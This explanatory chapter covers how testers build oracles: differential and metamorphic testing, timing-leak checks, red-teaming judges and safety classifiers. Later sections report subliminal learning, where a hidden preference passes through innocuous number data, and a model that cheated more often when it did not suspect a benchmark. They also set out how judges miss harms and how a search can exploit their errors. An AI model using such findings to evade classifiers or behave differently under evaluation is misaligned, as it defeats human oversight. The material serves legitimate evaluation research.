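Charoenwet and colleagues first tried this on seven textbook algorithms, writing two correct versions and one faulty version of each. The faulty version always differed from the correct one, and in five cases the two correct versions didn't differ at all. But two correct programs for finding a greatest common divisor were 0.71 apart, while a faulty bubble sort was 0.58 from a correct one. The size of the difference therefore can't separate faults from harmless rewrites.

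A further test of FuzzSight used 18 real regressions, which are bugs that a change introduces into working code. The fuzzers' inputs reached the relevant code in 16 cases, and FuzzSight flagged 12 of those 16 (75 percent). In 5 of the 12, it also flagged a change unrelated to the bug, often because faulty data had spread to that part of the program. Treating connected locations as one reduced this to 2. Three tools that analyse code without running it pointed to the faulty block in only 1 of the 18 cases.

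The results for security vulnerabilities were weaker. FuzzSight flagged 37 of 118 known vulnerabilities in eight programs, with rates ranging from 10 to 58 percent across programs. Charoenwet and colleagues emphasise that it flagged "up to 80%" of those that fuzzers had failed to trigger in 24 hours. That figure comes from one program, where it flagged 4 of 5, and the total for all eight programs was 8 of 20.

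In the vulnerability test, FuzzSight compared each faulty program with a repaired one, but a tester looking for an unknown vulnerability has no repaired version. Comparing the program with an earlier release would not reveal a bug present in both, because mined relations describe what a program used to do, whether or not that was right. They are therefore better suited to finding regressions than old faults.

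### AI answers that nobody can check

The same approach works for AI systems when people can't judge the answers. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) looked for answers that broke simple logical rules in three such tasks. A chess engine may play better than any human judge, nobody yet knows whether a forecast will come true, and legal decisions often have no agreed right answer.

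Testers found inconsistent answers from three systems. A chess engine gave opposite evaluations of boards that were equivalent under the rules. GPT-4 predicted that sports records would get better and then worse, although a record can't get worse. An AI judge refused a defendant bail but granted it after the testers added a felony to his or her criminal record. Either bail decision might look reasonable by itself, so testers can see the problem only by comparing the two.

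For forecasts, an inconsistency also shows how large the error must be. Suppose a model gives a 60 percent chance that a law will pass by June and a 60 percent chance that it won't. The true probabilities must add up to 100 percent, but the forecasts add up to 120. At least one forecast is therefore at least 10 points too high. In general, if the two forecasts add up to *S*, then

larger of the two errors ≥ |S − 1| / 2

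Passing this check does not show that a model forecasts well, because a model that answers 50 percent to every yes-or-no question passes perfectly and is useless as a forecaster.

Fluri and colleagues found inconsistencies regardless of how well a model performed, so a violation proves a mistake but doesn't show that the model is weak. They tested models from 2023, and their findings don't show how consistent current ones are. The rules also vary in strength. The chess rule follows from the game, whereas the bail rule rests on the view that a worse criminal record should never help a defendant. Most people would accept that view, but it is still a judgement. A person or a language model can propose a rule, and a poor one makes the oracle unreliable.

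### When programs share a mistake

Differential testing cannot detect a failure if all the programs give the same wrong answer. Engineers had already met this problem in N-version programming, a method for making critical systems more reliable. Several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions and uses the majority output. Supporters also proposed using two versions as a test oracle, accepting any output on which they agree. Both uses depend on the versions failing independently.

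Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran the versions on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a separate, heavily tested program.

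Six versions never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1 percent of the inputs. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. Under Knight and Leveson's statistical model, independent failures would have produced only about 126 inputs on which two or more versions failed.

Some pairs were much worse than this average. Version 8 failed 323 times and version 25 failed 97 times. If their failures were independent, the expected number of shared failures would be

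1,000,000 × (323 / 1,000,000) × (97 / 1,000,000) ≈ 0.03

Versions 8 and 25 failed together 94 times, even though they were written at different universities. A tester who used version 8 as the oracle for version 25 might have missed 94 of version 25's 97 failures. Version 9 would have caught all 97, because it never failed on the same input as version 25.

The word "might" is necessary because Knight and Leveson counted failures on the same input, whether or not the wrong outputs were identical. Each run produced 241 true-or-false results, and a mistake in any of them counted as a failure. Two versions that got the same result wrong must have given the same wrong value, but they could also have failed on different results, and comparing all 241 would reveal that difference.

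About half of the 45 faults involved more than one version. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds the numbers. When checking whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one programmer remembered that the angle between them could be 0 degrees but forgot that it could be 180. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the study. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of making inaccurate statements about it.

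Yang and colleagues, by contrast, never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output for a Csmith program. They suggest this is because most of the bugs occur while a compiler is working on its internal version of the code, which differs greatly between compilers. However, they could notice a shared mistake only if another compiler disagreed, whereas Knight and Leveson had a separate program to check against. They would therefore have missed any mistake common to every compiler they tested.

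Both findings can be true. The students made the same mistakes because the problem required them all to reason about the same angles, whereas the compiler bugs came mostly from optimisation, which each team had designed in its own way. Differential testing is therefore likely to work best where the programs use different methods, and worst where the specification leads every programmer to the same mistake.

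Metamorphic testing is more prone to shared mistakes because the same program produces both results. Lin and colleagues note that two equivalent queries often use the same faulty function and so return the same wrong answer.

N-version programming used to be limited mainly to safety-critical systems because writing several versions of a program was expensive. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with it again, because language models can now write many versions cheaply. Testers could also compare programs produced this way. But Knight and Leveson's students made the same mistakes despite differences in education and experience, and versions written by a single model may have even more in common.

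## Which failures cannot be seen in any single run?

Differential and metamorphic testing compare runs because nobody knows the right answer. Some requirements need a comparison even when the tester has a complete specification, because no single run can violate them. For example, a program's response times should reveal nothing to outsiders about a password. A single response time reveals nothing, so the tester has to check whether the difference between two does.

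Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, set out the formal distinction. They treat a run as the sequence of states a system passes through, and a system as the set *T* of all the runs it can produce. A requirement can then take either of two forms:

- A property of single runs is a set *P* of allowed runs. The system satisfies it if every one of its runs is allowed: T ⊆ P.
- A hyperproperty is a set *H* of allowed sets of runs. The system satisfies it if its runs, taken together, form one of those sets: T ∈ H.

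"Never write to the network after reading a file" is a property of single runs, so one run can show that a program violates it. Any property of single runs can be rewritten as a hyperproperty that allows a set of runs exactly when every run in the set is allowed, but some hyperproperties can't be rewritten as properties of single runs.

Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a program that may print 0, 1 or a secret bit. The policy is that the possible outputs must not depend on the secret, and the program complies because 0 and 1 are always both possible. If a developer simplifies the program so that it always prints the secret bit, it breaks the policy, even though every run of the new program was already possible in the old one. This could not happen if the policy were a property of single runs, because removing runs never breaks such a property.

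### A login routine that leaks its PIN

Suppose a login routine compares a four-digit guess with the stored PIN from left to right and stops at the first wrong digit. Comparing each digit takes one millisecond. If the guess is 4000 and the PIN is 4271, the routine compares two digits before rejecting the guess. If the PIN is 7139, it compares only one.

Here are that routine and two safe ones, all given the guess 4000:

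| Routine | PIN is 4271 | PIN is 7139 | Does the time depend on the PIN? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes 1 ms | Rejected after 1 ms | Rejected after 1 ms | No |
| Always takes 2 ms | Rejected after 2 ms | Rejected after 2 ms | No |
| Stops at the first wrong digit | Rejected after 2 ms | Rejected after 1 ms | Yes |

Both runs of the leaky routine also appear in the rows for the safe routines. An oracle that judges one run at a time and raises no false alarms on the safe routines must pass all four of their runs, so it also passes both runs of the leaky routine. This holds even if the oracle has access to the stored PIN, so giving it more information about each run doesn't help.

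The leak lets an attacker find the PIN in at most 40 guesses, whereas trying every PIN could take 10,000. The attacker tries 0000, 1000, 2000 and so on, keeps whichever first digit takes longest to reject, and then does the same for each remaining position.

A stricter rule for single runs would catch the leak. If every rejection must take exactly 2 ms, the leaky routine breaks the rule when the PIN is 7139. But the safe routine that always takes 1 ms breaks it too. Such a rule works well if the developers have agreed on a fixed time in advance, but it isn't a general test for leaks in other people's programs.

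### Running two copies

The usual remedy is to run two copies of the program and treat them as one larger program:

1. Give both copies the same public input, such as the same guess.
2. Give each copy its own secret.
3. Run the copies separately, so that neither affects the other.
4. Flag a failure if an outsider could tell their results apart.

One run of the combined program contains a run of each copy, so an ordinary oracle can check it. *Specification and Verification of Side Channel Declassification* (2009) traces this idea to 2003 and its name, self-composition, to 2004. Gruner and colleagues use the same kind of pair of runs to search for information leaks, changing a secret and looking for a change in the output.

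*ct-fuzz* (He, Emmi and Ciocarlie, 2019) adapts the method to an ordinary fuzzer. If a fuzzer generated both inputs at random, their public parts would hardly ever match. For a single 32-bit number, the chance is about one in four billion. The tool instead reads one value for each public input and two for each secret, then starts two copies of the program. It records the branches each copy takes and the memory addresses it uses. If the records differ, the tool deliberately crashes, so the fuzzer can keep its crash oracle, as it does with AddressSanitizer.

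This tool would flag the PIN routine without measuring time, because the two copies take different branches. A difference in the record doesn't always produce a difference in time, though. In one of He and colleagues' examples, a program encrypts each secret digit by looking it up in a ten-entry table. The tool reports a leak because the address depends on the digit. But on a typical processor, the whole table fits in one line of the cache, the small fast memory that holds recently used data. After the first lookup, later ones are likely to take the same time whatever the digit. The tool therefore has another setting that compares whether each access found its data in the cache.

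The tester must also decide which differences are legitimate. *Model Counting Modulo Theories* (2015) points out that a password check breaks the strict rule that a secret must not affect public output, because the reply reveals whether the guess was right. A login routine has to reveal that much, so the tester should avoid false alarms by comparing only pairs of runs in which the guess is wrong for both secrets.

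Two copies are not always enough. Suppose a system splits a key into five parts, and anyone who has all five can reconstruct it. Each run may print one part, but the system must never reveal all of them. Four runs can reveal at most four parts, so a tester needs five copies. Clarkson and Schneider prove more generally that if *k* or fewer partial runs are always enough to prove a violation, a tester can turn the requirement into a property of single runs of *k* combined copies.

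Other requirements are that a certain run must exist. One policy for systems that behave unpredictably requires that for any two runs, there is a third with the secret inputs of one and the public events of the other. An outsider who sees the public events then can't rule out any of the secrets. *Verifying Hyperliveness* (2020) explains that checking requirements of this form generally takes more than self-composition. A tester who hasn't seen the third run can't conclude that the system is unable to produce it.

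### Revizor and the written contract

*Revizor* (Oleksenko, Fetzer and colleagues, 2021) used pairs of runs to test Intel processors for leaks through the cache. These processors, like the AMD ones Ormandy tested, sometimes run instructions early on a wrong guess and then undo them, but the cache may still hold data they read. Another program can detect which parts of the cache changed, which may reveal a secret.

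Processors reveal some information this way in normal operation, so the tester first needs a written contract that states what an attacker may learn. Revizor, the fuzzer, then generates a random program and many inputs, and obtains two records for each input. The contract trace lists what the contract allows an attacker to observe, and a software emulator of the processor calculates it. The hardware trace shows which parts of the cache the real processor used. A violation is a pair of inputs with equal contract traces but different hardware traces. For a program *p*, inputs *d* and *d′*, and a starting state *c* of the processor, compliance means that

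Contract(p, d) = Contract(p, d′) implies Hardware(p, d, c) = Hardware(p, d′, c)

Revizor compares contract traces only with each other, and does the same with hardware traces. It therefore doesn't need a model of the processor's internal design, which manufacturers don't publish in full.

A short program shows how the contract affects the verdict. It reads item *x* of one array, then reads item *y* of a second array only if *y* is less than 10. Suppose the arrays begin at addresses 100 and 200, and *x* is 10. If *y* is 20 or 30, the program should not read the second array, but the processor may wrongly predict that *y* is less than 10 and read it anyway.

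| Trace | y = 20 | y = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Contract A: addresses read in normal operation | 110 | 110 |
| Contract B: also addresses read after a wrong guess about a branch | 110, 220 | 110, 230 |
| Hardware | 110, 220 | 110, 230 |

The pair violates contract A because the contract traces match but the hardware traces differ. The same processor behaviour does not violate contract B, under which the contract traces already differ.

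Oleksenko and colleagues found this pattern on a real Intel Skylake processor, which they tested for up to 24 hours per contract. In one set of tests, the programs used memory but contained no conditional branches, and a security patch was off. In the other, the programs also contained branches and the patch was on.

| What the contract permits beyond normal operation | No branches, patch off | Branches, patch on |
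|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Violation | Violation |
| Leaks from reads that run before an earlier write has taken effect | None found | Violation |
| Leaks from wrongly guessed branches | Violation | None found |

Under the strictest contract, Revizor needed about 5 minutes on average to find the branch leak and 73 minutes to find the early-read leak. Such leaks occur in many random programs, and the fuzzer has to find only one of those programs.

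A looser contract can also expose new leaks by permitting the ones testers already know. When Oleksenko and colleagues permitted both kinds of leak in the table and added division instructions, Revizor still found a violation. The time a division takes depends on the numbers being divided. If it finishes quickly, a later read can reach the cache before the processor cancels the read, so the cache reveals something about those numbers. Nobody had described this variant to the fuzzer. Existing defences blocked it, so it mattered more for the design of future ones.

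A result of "None found" does not prove compliance. A reviewer who repeated the experiments found a violation in one of the "None found" cases above, where the contract permitted early reads. The violation was another new variant, which the patch blocks. Revizor also observes only one cache, and only after the program has finished, so it can't detect leaks elsewhere or leaks that depend on the order of the reads.

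Real processors also produce false differences. A processor's predictions depend on what it ran before, so Revizor swaps the two inputs' places in the test sequence and drops the report if their position caused the difference. It also repeats each measurement 50 times and ignores traces that occur only once. Ignoring them may hide a rare leak, but Oleksenko and colleagues accepted the risk because somebody has to investigate each report by hand. They checked a few violations from each experiment and found no false alarms.

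### Failures that are rates

A pair of runs can prove that a program leaks a secret, but no fixed number of runs can prove that an average is too high. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a rule that the mean response time over all runs must not exceed one second. If 99 responses take 0.5 seconds and one takes 20, the mean is about 0.7 seconds, so the system complies despite the slow response. If the responses seen so far average five seconds, enough quick ones could still bring the mean below the limit, so the tester can only judge how likely a violation is.

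Unequal treatment of two groups often cannot be seen in a single run. Suppose a program that screens loan applications approves 60 percent of qualified applicants from group A and 50 percent of equally qualified applicants from group B. A single refusal does not show unequal treatment, because the program refuses many qualified applicants from both groups.

With 100 applicants from each group, the tester would expect about 60 approvals against 50. But a program that approved 55 percent of both groups would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. A standard formula gives the number of applicants needed from each group:

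n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here *p₁* and *p₂* are the two approval rates. The value 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent when there is no gap, and 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap of the stated size. For rates of 60 and 50 percent,

n ≈ 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.25) / 0.01 ≈ 384

The tester therefore needs about 770 applicants in total. If the rates were 52 and 50 percent, the tester would need about 19,600, because detecting a gap one fifth as large takes about 25 times as many applicants.

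The usual search loop is poorly suited to comparing approval rates between groups. It checks each run separately and discards those that its oracle doesn't flag, whereas a rate has to include every run. A fuzzer also looks for unusual inputs, so the approval rates for those inputs may differ greatly from the rates for real applicants. If a search compares 1,000 pairs of groups at the 5 percent significance level, it will raise about 50 false alarms even when the program treats every group equally.

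Instead of comparing approval rates, a tester can sometimes submit two applications that differ only in the applicant's group and check whether the decision changes. If the program always gives the same answer to the same application, one changed decision shows that the group mattered. But a program that never reads the applicant's group can still approve the two groups at different rates, for instance because it relies on postcodes. It would pass every paired test, and the tester would find the gap only by comparing rates. Whether that gap is unfair depends on why the postcode matters, which the tester can't determine from the numbers alone.

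### A preference hidden in lists of numbers

Data for training AI models can have the same problem, with every example harmless by itself. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that one language model could pass a preference to another through data that didn't mention it. They called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment in many variations, using this procedure:

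1. Tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
2. Discard every answer that contains anything except three-digit numbers and separators.
3. Train a "student" model on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without showing it the instruction about cats.
4. Ask the student about its favourite animal in 50 different ways, 100 times each.

A typical training answer might be "412, 533, 654". A content classifier reading the answers one at a time would flag nothing, since a teacher with no interest in cats could have written any of them. The teacher's preference for cats affects how often it chooses certain digits. According to a summary by Nief and colleagues, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) found that the effect depends on the few places where the teacher and student would predict different digits. When they excluded those places from training,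 the effect disappeared.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect consistently in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models. In Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model with public weights, they found it for only four animals. Nief and colleagues found it for several more by varying the training method. Both teams trained Qwen with LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and learns a small addition to them. For a weight matrix *W₀*, the new matrix is

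W = W₀ + (α/r) × B × A

where *α* is a scaling factor. *B* has only *r* columns and *A* only *r* rows, and *r* is called the rank. For a matrix of 4,000 by 4,000, ordinary training adjusts 16 million numbers, whereas LoRA with rank 8 adjusts 64,000.

The table shows how often Qwen's answers named the target animal. The system prompt is the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. During training, Qwen used its default system prompt.

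| Animal | Before training | Best rank, same system prompt | Same rank, no system prompt | Rank 512, same system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 9.5% | 39.0% (rank 8) | 2.6% | 1.8% |
| Owl | 1.3% | 21.4% (rank 64) | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| Wolf | 8.9% | 50.4% (rank 32) | 12.9% | 10.3% |
| Eagle | 4.7% | 71.9% (rank 128) | 7.9% | 6.5% |

The effect is large under some conditions, but it mostly disappeared when the system prompt changed, when the rank was very high, or when ordinary training adjusted all the weights. Switching off the learned addition only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt removed most of the effect. Another model, Llama 3.1, showed almost no effect. Choosing the best of ten ranks makes the peaks look somewhat more typical than they are.

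Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an artifact of LoRA and an unreliable way to transmit behaviour. Their evidence is good for the small open models they tested, but the question remains open for OpenAI's models, where the effect was strongest, because OpenAI doesn't publish its fine-tuning method. They also cite later work by Morgulis and Hewitt, who transmitted preferences more consistently with a trained steering vector, which changes a model's internal activity directly.

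The measurement also had an oracle problem, because it counted only answers that contained the animal's exact name. Students trained to prefer wolves often chose "wolverine", which didn't count because it doesn't contain "wolf".

A tester who suspected a preference for cats could detect it easily. By the formula for two groups, about 30 independent answers from each model are enough to distinguish 39 percent from 9.5 percent. But the tester would have to ask about animals and use a system prompt like the one from training, and would find no hint of either choice in the numbers.

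Comparing sets of runs can also show whether a model behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tentatively reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs on one task, but in only 7 percent when the prompt described the task as a benchmark. Such suspicion can be very common. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute's December 2026 report found that Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 percent of runs of one pre-release test.

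## What do judge models and classifiers count as a failure in AI red teaming?

Most automated red teaming judges one reply at a time. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) described an early version in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. A language model writes each prompt, and a classifier estimates from the prompt and the target's reply how likely the reply is to be harmful. They tested a chatbot built on Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters, and trained a smaller version of Gopher to recognise offensive replies. This classifier flagged 18,444 of the replies to half a million generated questions, or 3.7 percent.

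The classifier checked only for offensive language, so a polite reply containing dangerous medical advice would not have counted as a failure. A tester can use another detector, such as a short program that searches for social security numbers, but has to choose it in advance.

Perez and colleagues considered misses worse than false alarms, because a person can recheck a flagged reply. They suggested lowering the classifier's threshold, which reduces misses but adds false alarms. This helps only if the classifier gives the missed replies somewhat raised scores. If it scores a bad reply as low as a harmless one, it will miss that reply at any useful threshold.

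### Where the definition of harm comes from

Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 red-teaming papers to see how they define harm. Only 5 wrote their own definition, 23 took one from earlier work, 18 left the decision to an existing model, and some combined these approaches. Another 23 gave no definition, yet 66 of the 76 reported an attack success rate.

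To find out how much the choice of evaluator matters, they gave the same replies to eight evaluators from those papers. They used 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a widely used collection, and an attack that adds text to each request. Two models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, gave 1,040 replies in total. Wan labelled them all by hand and counted 48 successful attacks.

| Evaluator | Replies flagged | Misses, out of 48 | False alarms |
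|---|---|---|---|
| List of refusal phrases (flags any reply without one) | 68 | 7 | 27 |
| Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety classifier | 65 | 3 | 20 |
| HarmBench classifier, built for a red-teaming benchmark | 33 | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI Moderation, a service that detects harmful text | 58 | 35 | 45 |
| GPT-4o, gives a score, no criteria stated | 48 | 16 | 16 |
| GPT-4o, gives a yes or no, no criteria stated | 50 | 10 | 12 |
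| GPT-4o, gives a score, criteria stated | 65 | 7 | 24 |
| GPT-4o, gives a yes or no, criteria stated | 47 | 9 | 8 |

One of the GPT-4o judges flagged 48 replies, the same number as Wan, but 16 of them were replies Wan had not flagged. It also missed 16 that Wan had flagged, so its errors cancelled out and its success rate matched Wan's.

Overall accuracy would also hide these differences, because a judge that flagged nothing would have agreed with Wan 95 percent of the time. The eight evaluators unanimously rejected 918 replies, most of which were presumably plain refusals. They disagreed about 112 replies, including 39 of the 48 successes.

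OpenAI Moderation has no category for misinformation, and 23 of its 35 misses were replies to requests for misinformation, such as fake news. A stronger attack would not have helped it find them. Many of its false alarms occurred because it classified each reply without the request and flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. Wan and colleagues also tried a classifier for toxic language, but harmful instructions seldom contain rude words, and it flagged 3 of the 1,040 replies and none of the 48 successes.

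Some disagreements were matters of interpretation. Llama-3 answered one request for fake news with a story about pirates who demand a victim's underwear. Llama Guard 3 and OpenAI Moderation flagged the story for violence, while the HarmBench classifier and the GPT-4o judge in the table's last row treated it as parody.

The choice of evaluator could reverse a comparison between models. By Wan's labels, the attack succeeded on 4.2 percent of requests to Llama-2 and 5.0 percent of requests to Llama-3, which is no real difference. The HarmBench classifier put the rates at 4.4 and 1.9 percent, so Llama-3 looked safer, though this gap was not statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests. OpenAI Moderation put them at 3.5 and 7.7 percent, so Llama-2 looked safer.

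The success rate also depended on the score threshold. With the first GPT-4o judge, it was 4.6 percent when the researchers counted scores of 3 or more out of 5 as successes, and 1.3 percent when they counted only the maximum score, as some papers do.

All the labels behind these counts came from one person, who wrote the criterion after a pilot round and couldn't check every factual claim in the replies. With 48 successes, Llama Guard 3's true miss rate on such replies could be from about 1 to 17 percent. The two target models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer models may fail in ways that are easier or harder to judge. The finding that OpenAI's service has no misinformation category is more certain than these counts, because it follows from how OpenAI designed the service.

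### Failures that no category covers

A gap in one classifier matters less if another covers it. In *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says*, Egal and Taskin (2026) looked for a gap common to many classifiers by comparing the definitions of 174 harm categories from 17 safety taxonomies, which list the harms that classifiers and benchmarks check for. Of the 144 definitions clear enough to classify, 104 describe the model's output, 25 the user's intent, and 15 the user's own situation or the system's effect on the user.

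None of the taxonomies covers a user who tells a chatbot that somebody else is hurting them. In one example, a child asks for help with homework about volcanoes and mentions that her arm hurts, because her mother's boyfriend gets angry when she makes mistakes. Many of the taxonomies include child abuse, but as something the model must not describe or encourage. One benchmark for child safety has a category called "Domestic Harm, Neglect & Home Instability", but it too covers only what the model may write.

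A classifier that detects harmful text would probably miss the failure in a reply that explains volcanoes but ignores the child's injury, because every sentence in the reply is harmless.

Egal and Taskin also sent five invented messages of this kind to six public chatbots in August 2026. None of the 30 replies asked the open follow-up question that guidance on interviewing children recommends. All six chatbots recognised the abuse when a child said it was happening to a friend and asked how to keep it secret, but they did much worse when a child mentioned their own injury in passing.

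The test was small, and the two researchers scored the replies themselves. It also doesn't show that the missing category caused the poor replies, because developers can train models for situations their published taxonomies leave out. The review of definitions is stronger evidence, at least for the 144 the researchers could classify.

Egal and Taskin don't recommend simply building a detector. Children often say things like "my dad yelled at me", so a sensitive detector would raise thousands of false alarms. Existing classifiers also block or refuse whatever they flag, which would silence the child. Notifying a parent could be dangerous if the parent is responsible.

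### Compliance or usable harm

Even within a category, researchers disagree about what makes an attack successful. Some count any reply that complies with a harmful request, and others count only replies that could help somebody cause harm. Wan's criterion combined the two. For serious requests such as hacking, a reply counted if it gave steps, even ones that wouldn't work, but fake news counted only if it was believable.

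Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026), in *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, measured how far apart these two definitions can be. They collected 154 replies in which a model had chosen to give a deliberately false answer instead of refusing. Such a reply looks like compliance but should be of little use to an attacker. They then ran five judge set-ups on the replies:

| Judge set-up | False answers counted as successes |
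|---|---|
| A language model giving one overall verdict | 57.8% |
| The same, with web search | 57.1% |
| StrongREJECT, which scores how specific and convincing a reply is | 95.5% |
| JADES, which splits the request into smaller questions and scores each answer | 79.2% |
| JADES with added fact-checking | 81.8% |

The paper's own method, SEAV, splits a reply into steps, checks each step against web sources, and checks whether the steps are in a workable order. It still counted 42.2 percent of the false answers as successes. Nobody confirmed that every answer was false, so some of these verdicts may be correct.

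A second test used 137 ordinary how-to guides. The researchers rearranged each guide so that at least one step came before something it depended on, which should make the instructions fail. StrongREJECT changed its verdict on 1.5 percent of the guides it had previously counted as successes, compared with 61 percent for SEAV. StrongREJECT therefore seems to measure whether a reply sounds like useful instructions more than whether someone could follow them.

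Whether these judges are wrong depends on what the tester wants to know. A company testing whether its model refuses dangerous requests should count a false answer as a failure, because the model didn't refuse, but a security analyst estimating how much a model helps attackers should not count it. When Wu and colleagues applied the stricter definition to samples from four public benchmarks, SEAV rejected 22 to 51 percent of the recorded successes in three of them.

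### Judges under attack

Developers usually validate a judge on a fixed set of replies, where it often agrees closely with people. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tests whether that agreement holds in real red teaming, where attacks can distort replies and each target model writes in its own style. The researchers ran five attacks on four open models and compared four judges with 6,642 human labels. The labels measured compliance, so a reply could count as harmful even if its instructions would not work.

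They then drew a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies for each attack and model, so that guessing would be right half the time. Most judges did little better. The paper gives their average accuracy as 57 percent in one place and 53 percent in another. Accuracy also varied with the target model. When the researchers sent requests without any attack, the HarmBench classifier correctly classified 45 percent of Llama-3.1-8B's replies and 58 percent of those from a larger Gemma model.

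Changing the threshold didn't solve the problem. On Llama-3.1-8B's replies, one judge scored a randomly chosen harmful reply higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 48 to 64 percent of the time, depending on the attack. Guessing would do so 50 percent of the time.

However, the researchers labelled only the replies that StrongREJECT had flagged, which excluded most of the plain refusals, the easiest replies to judge. The near-chance accuracy therefore applies to those flagged replies, not to all replies. In Wan's data, every evaluator agreed on almost nine replies in ten.

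False alarms inflate success rates because each one counts as a successful attack. An attack called Best-of-N tries many slightly altered versions of a request and keeps the reply most likely to be harmful. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for false alarms and the lowest afterwards. They multiplied each success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that are actually harmful. Precision can't exceed 100 percent, so this correction can't raise a success rate. A full correction would also add the harmful replies that the judge missed, but the study had no labels for those.

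### Replies that nobody labels

Researchers often label only the replies that a judge model flags, because this saves a lot of work. Suppose an attack produces 10,000 replies, of which 100 are harmful. The judge flags 80 of these and 120 harmless ones. Labelling the 200 flagged replies shows that 40 percent are harmful. The 20 harmful replies that the judge missed are among 9,800 unflagged ones, so a labeller would have to read about 490 replies to find each one.

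The labels for the flagged replies can be used to count the judge's false alarms but not the harmful replies it missed. The labels would be the same whether it had missed 20 or 2,000.

Medical researchers call this verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of a blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors usually recommend a biopsy only if the result is above a threshold, so they have little information about cancer in men below it. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that checking only positive results makes a test seem to miss fewer cases than it does. If reviewers check only the replies that a judge flags, every harmful reply in the labelled set is one that the judge caught, so its miss rate appears to be zero.

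A random sample that includes unflagged replies avoids the problem. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) used such a sample of 270 replies, which two experts labelled. The judge missed 26 harmful replies and raised 10 false alarms. The paper reports a false negative rate of 9.6 percent, but this divides the misses by all 270 replies, including the harmless ones. Its other figures imply that about 194 replies were harmful, so the judge missed about 13 percent of them.

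*Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), which tested AI agents that remember earlier tasks, found the opposite pattern. A person labelled both the replies the judge had flagged and those it hadn't. When the agents used their memory, the judge flagged 175 unsafe replies and missed 2, but it also wrongly flagged 112 safe ones. The two studies used different judges, tasks and definitions, so a tester can't assume judges generally err in one direction.

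When failures are rare, people have to read many randomly sampled replies to find one that the judge missed. In the example with 10,000 replies, a random sample of 500 unflagged replies would probably contain one miss or none. A second judge could select unflagged replies for a person to read, but this helps only if it detects failures that the first judge misses.

### When the search learns from the judge

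A search can collect a judge's false alarms simply by trying often enough. Let *f* be the chance that the judge flags a harmless reply. If its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With *f* = 0.01 and 100 attempts, the chance of at least one false flag is 63 percent. If one flag counted as a successful attack, a model that never gave a harmful reply would appear to fail on nearly two thirds of the requests. Best-of-N can make up to 10,000 attempts per request. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged replies for each request instead of stopping at the first.

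The problem grows when the search uses the flags to write new prompts. Suppose 100 of 100,000 replies are harmful, and the judge flags 90 of them along with 1 percent of the harmless replies. That produces 999 false alarms, so only about 8 percent of the flagged replies are real failures. A program that imitates the prompts behind the flagged replies will mostly imitate prompts that caused false alarms, which may make false alarms even more common in the next round.

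The judge's misses also affect the search. A prompt that causes a failure outside the judge's criteria gets a low score, so the program abandons it and moves away from that kind of failure. A coverage-guided fuzzer, by contrast, keeps an input that reaches new code even when its oracle detects no failure.

Perez and colleagues found that such a search can become very narrow. They trained the model that wrote the questions to maximise the classifier's score. In the most strongly optimised version, the classifier rated over 40 percent of the chatbot's replies as offensive, compared with 3.7 percent before. But 78 percent of the questions contained the word "invisible", because the model kept repeating one pattern that worked. The search may well have found real failures, but most of them were of the same kind.

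*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a clearer case of exploiting the judge, from work on agents that improve their own instructions. The judge gave higher scores to explanations that contained certain keywords, so the optimiser changed the instructions to make every explanation begin with a standard passage full of those words. This raised the score but added nothing to the explanations. The researchers had a similar problem when they tuned the judge. Its labels exactly matched human labels 80 percent of the time on the small tuning set, but only 51.9 percent of the time on the full set.

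Evidence for this effect in attacks on chatbots is weaker. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that human ratings of harm didn't clearly rise as attacks continued to optimise their prompts, which would fit a search that was exploiting the judge's errors. But the judges' scores didn't rise consistently either. The researchers also labelled only flagged replies, so the labelled replies from early in the optimisation already included many non-refusals.

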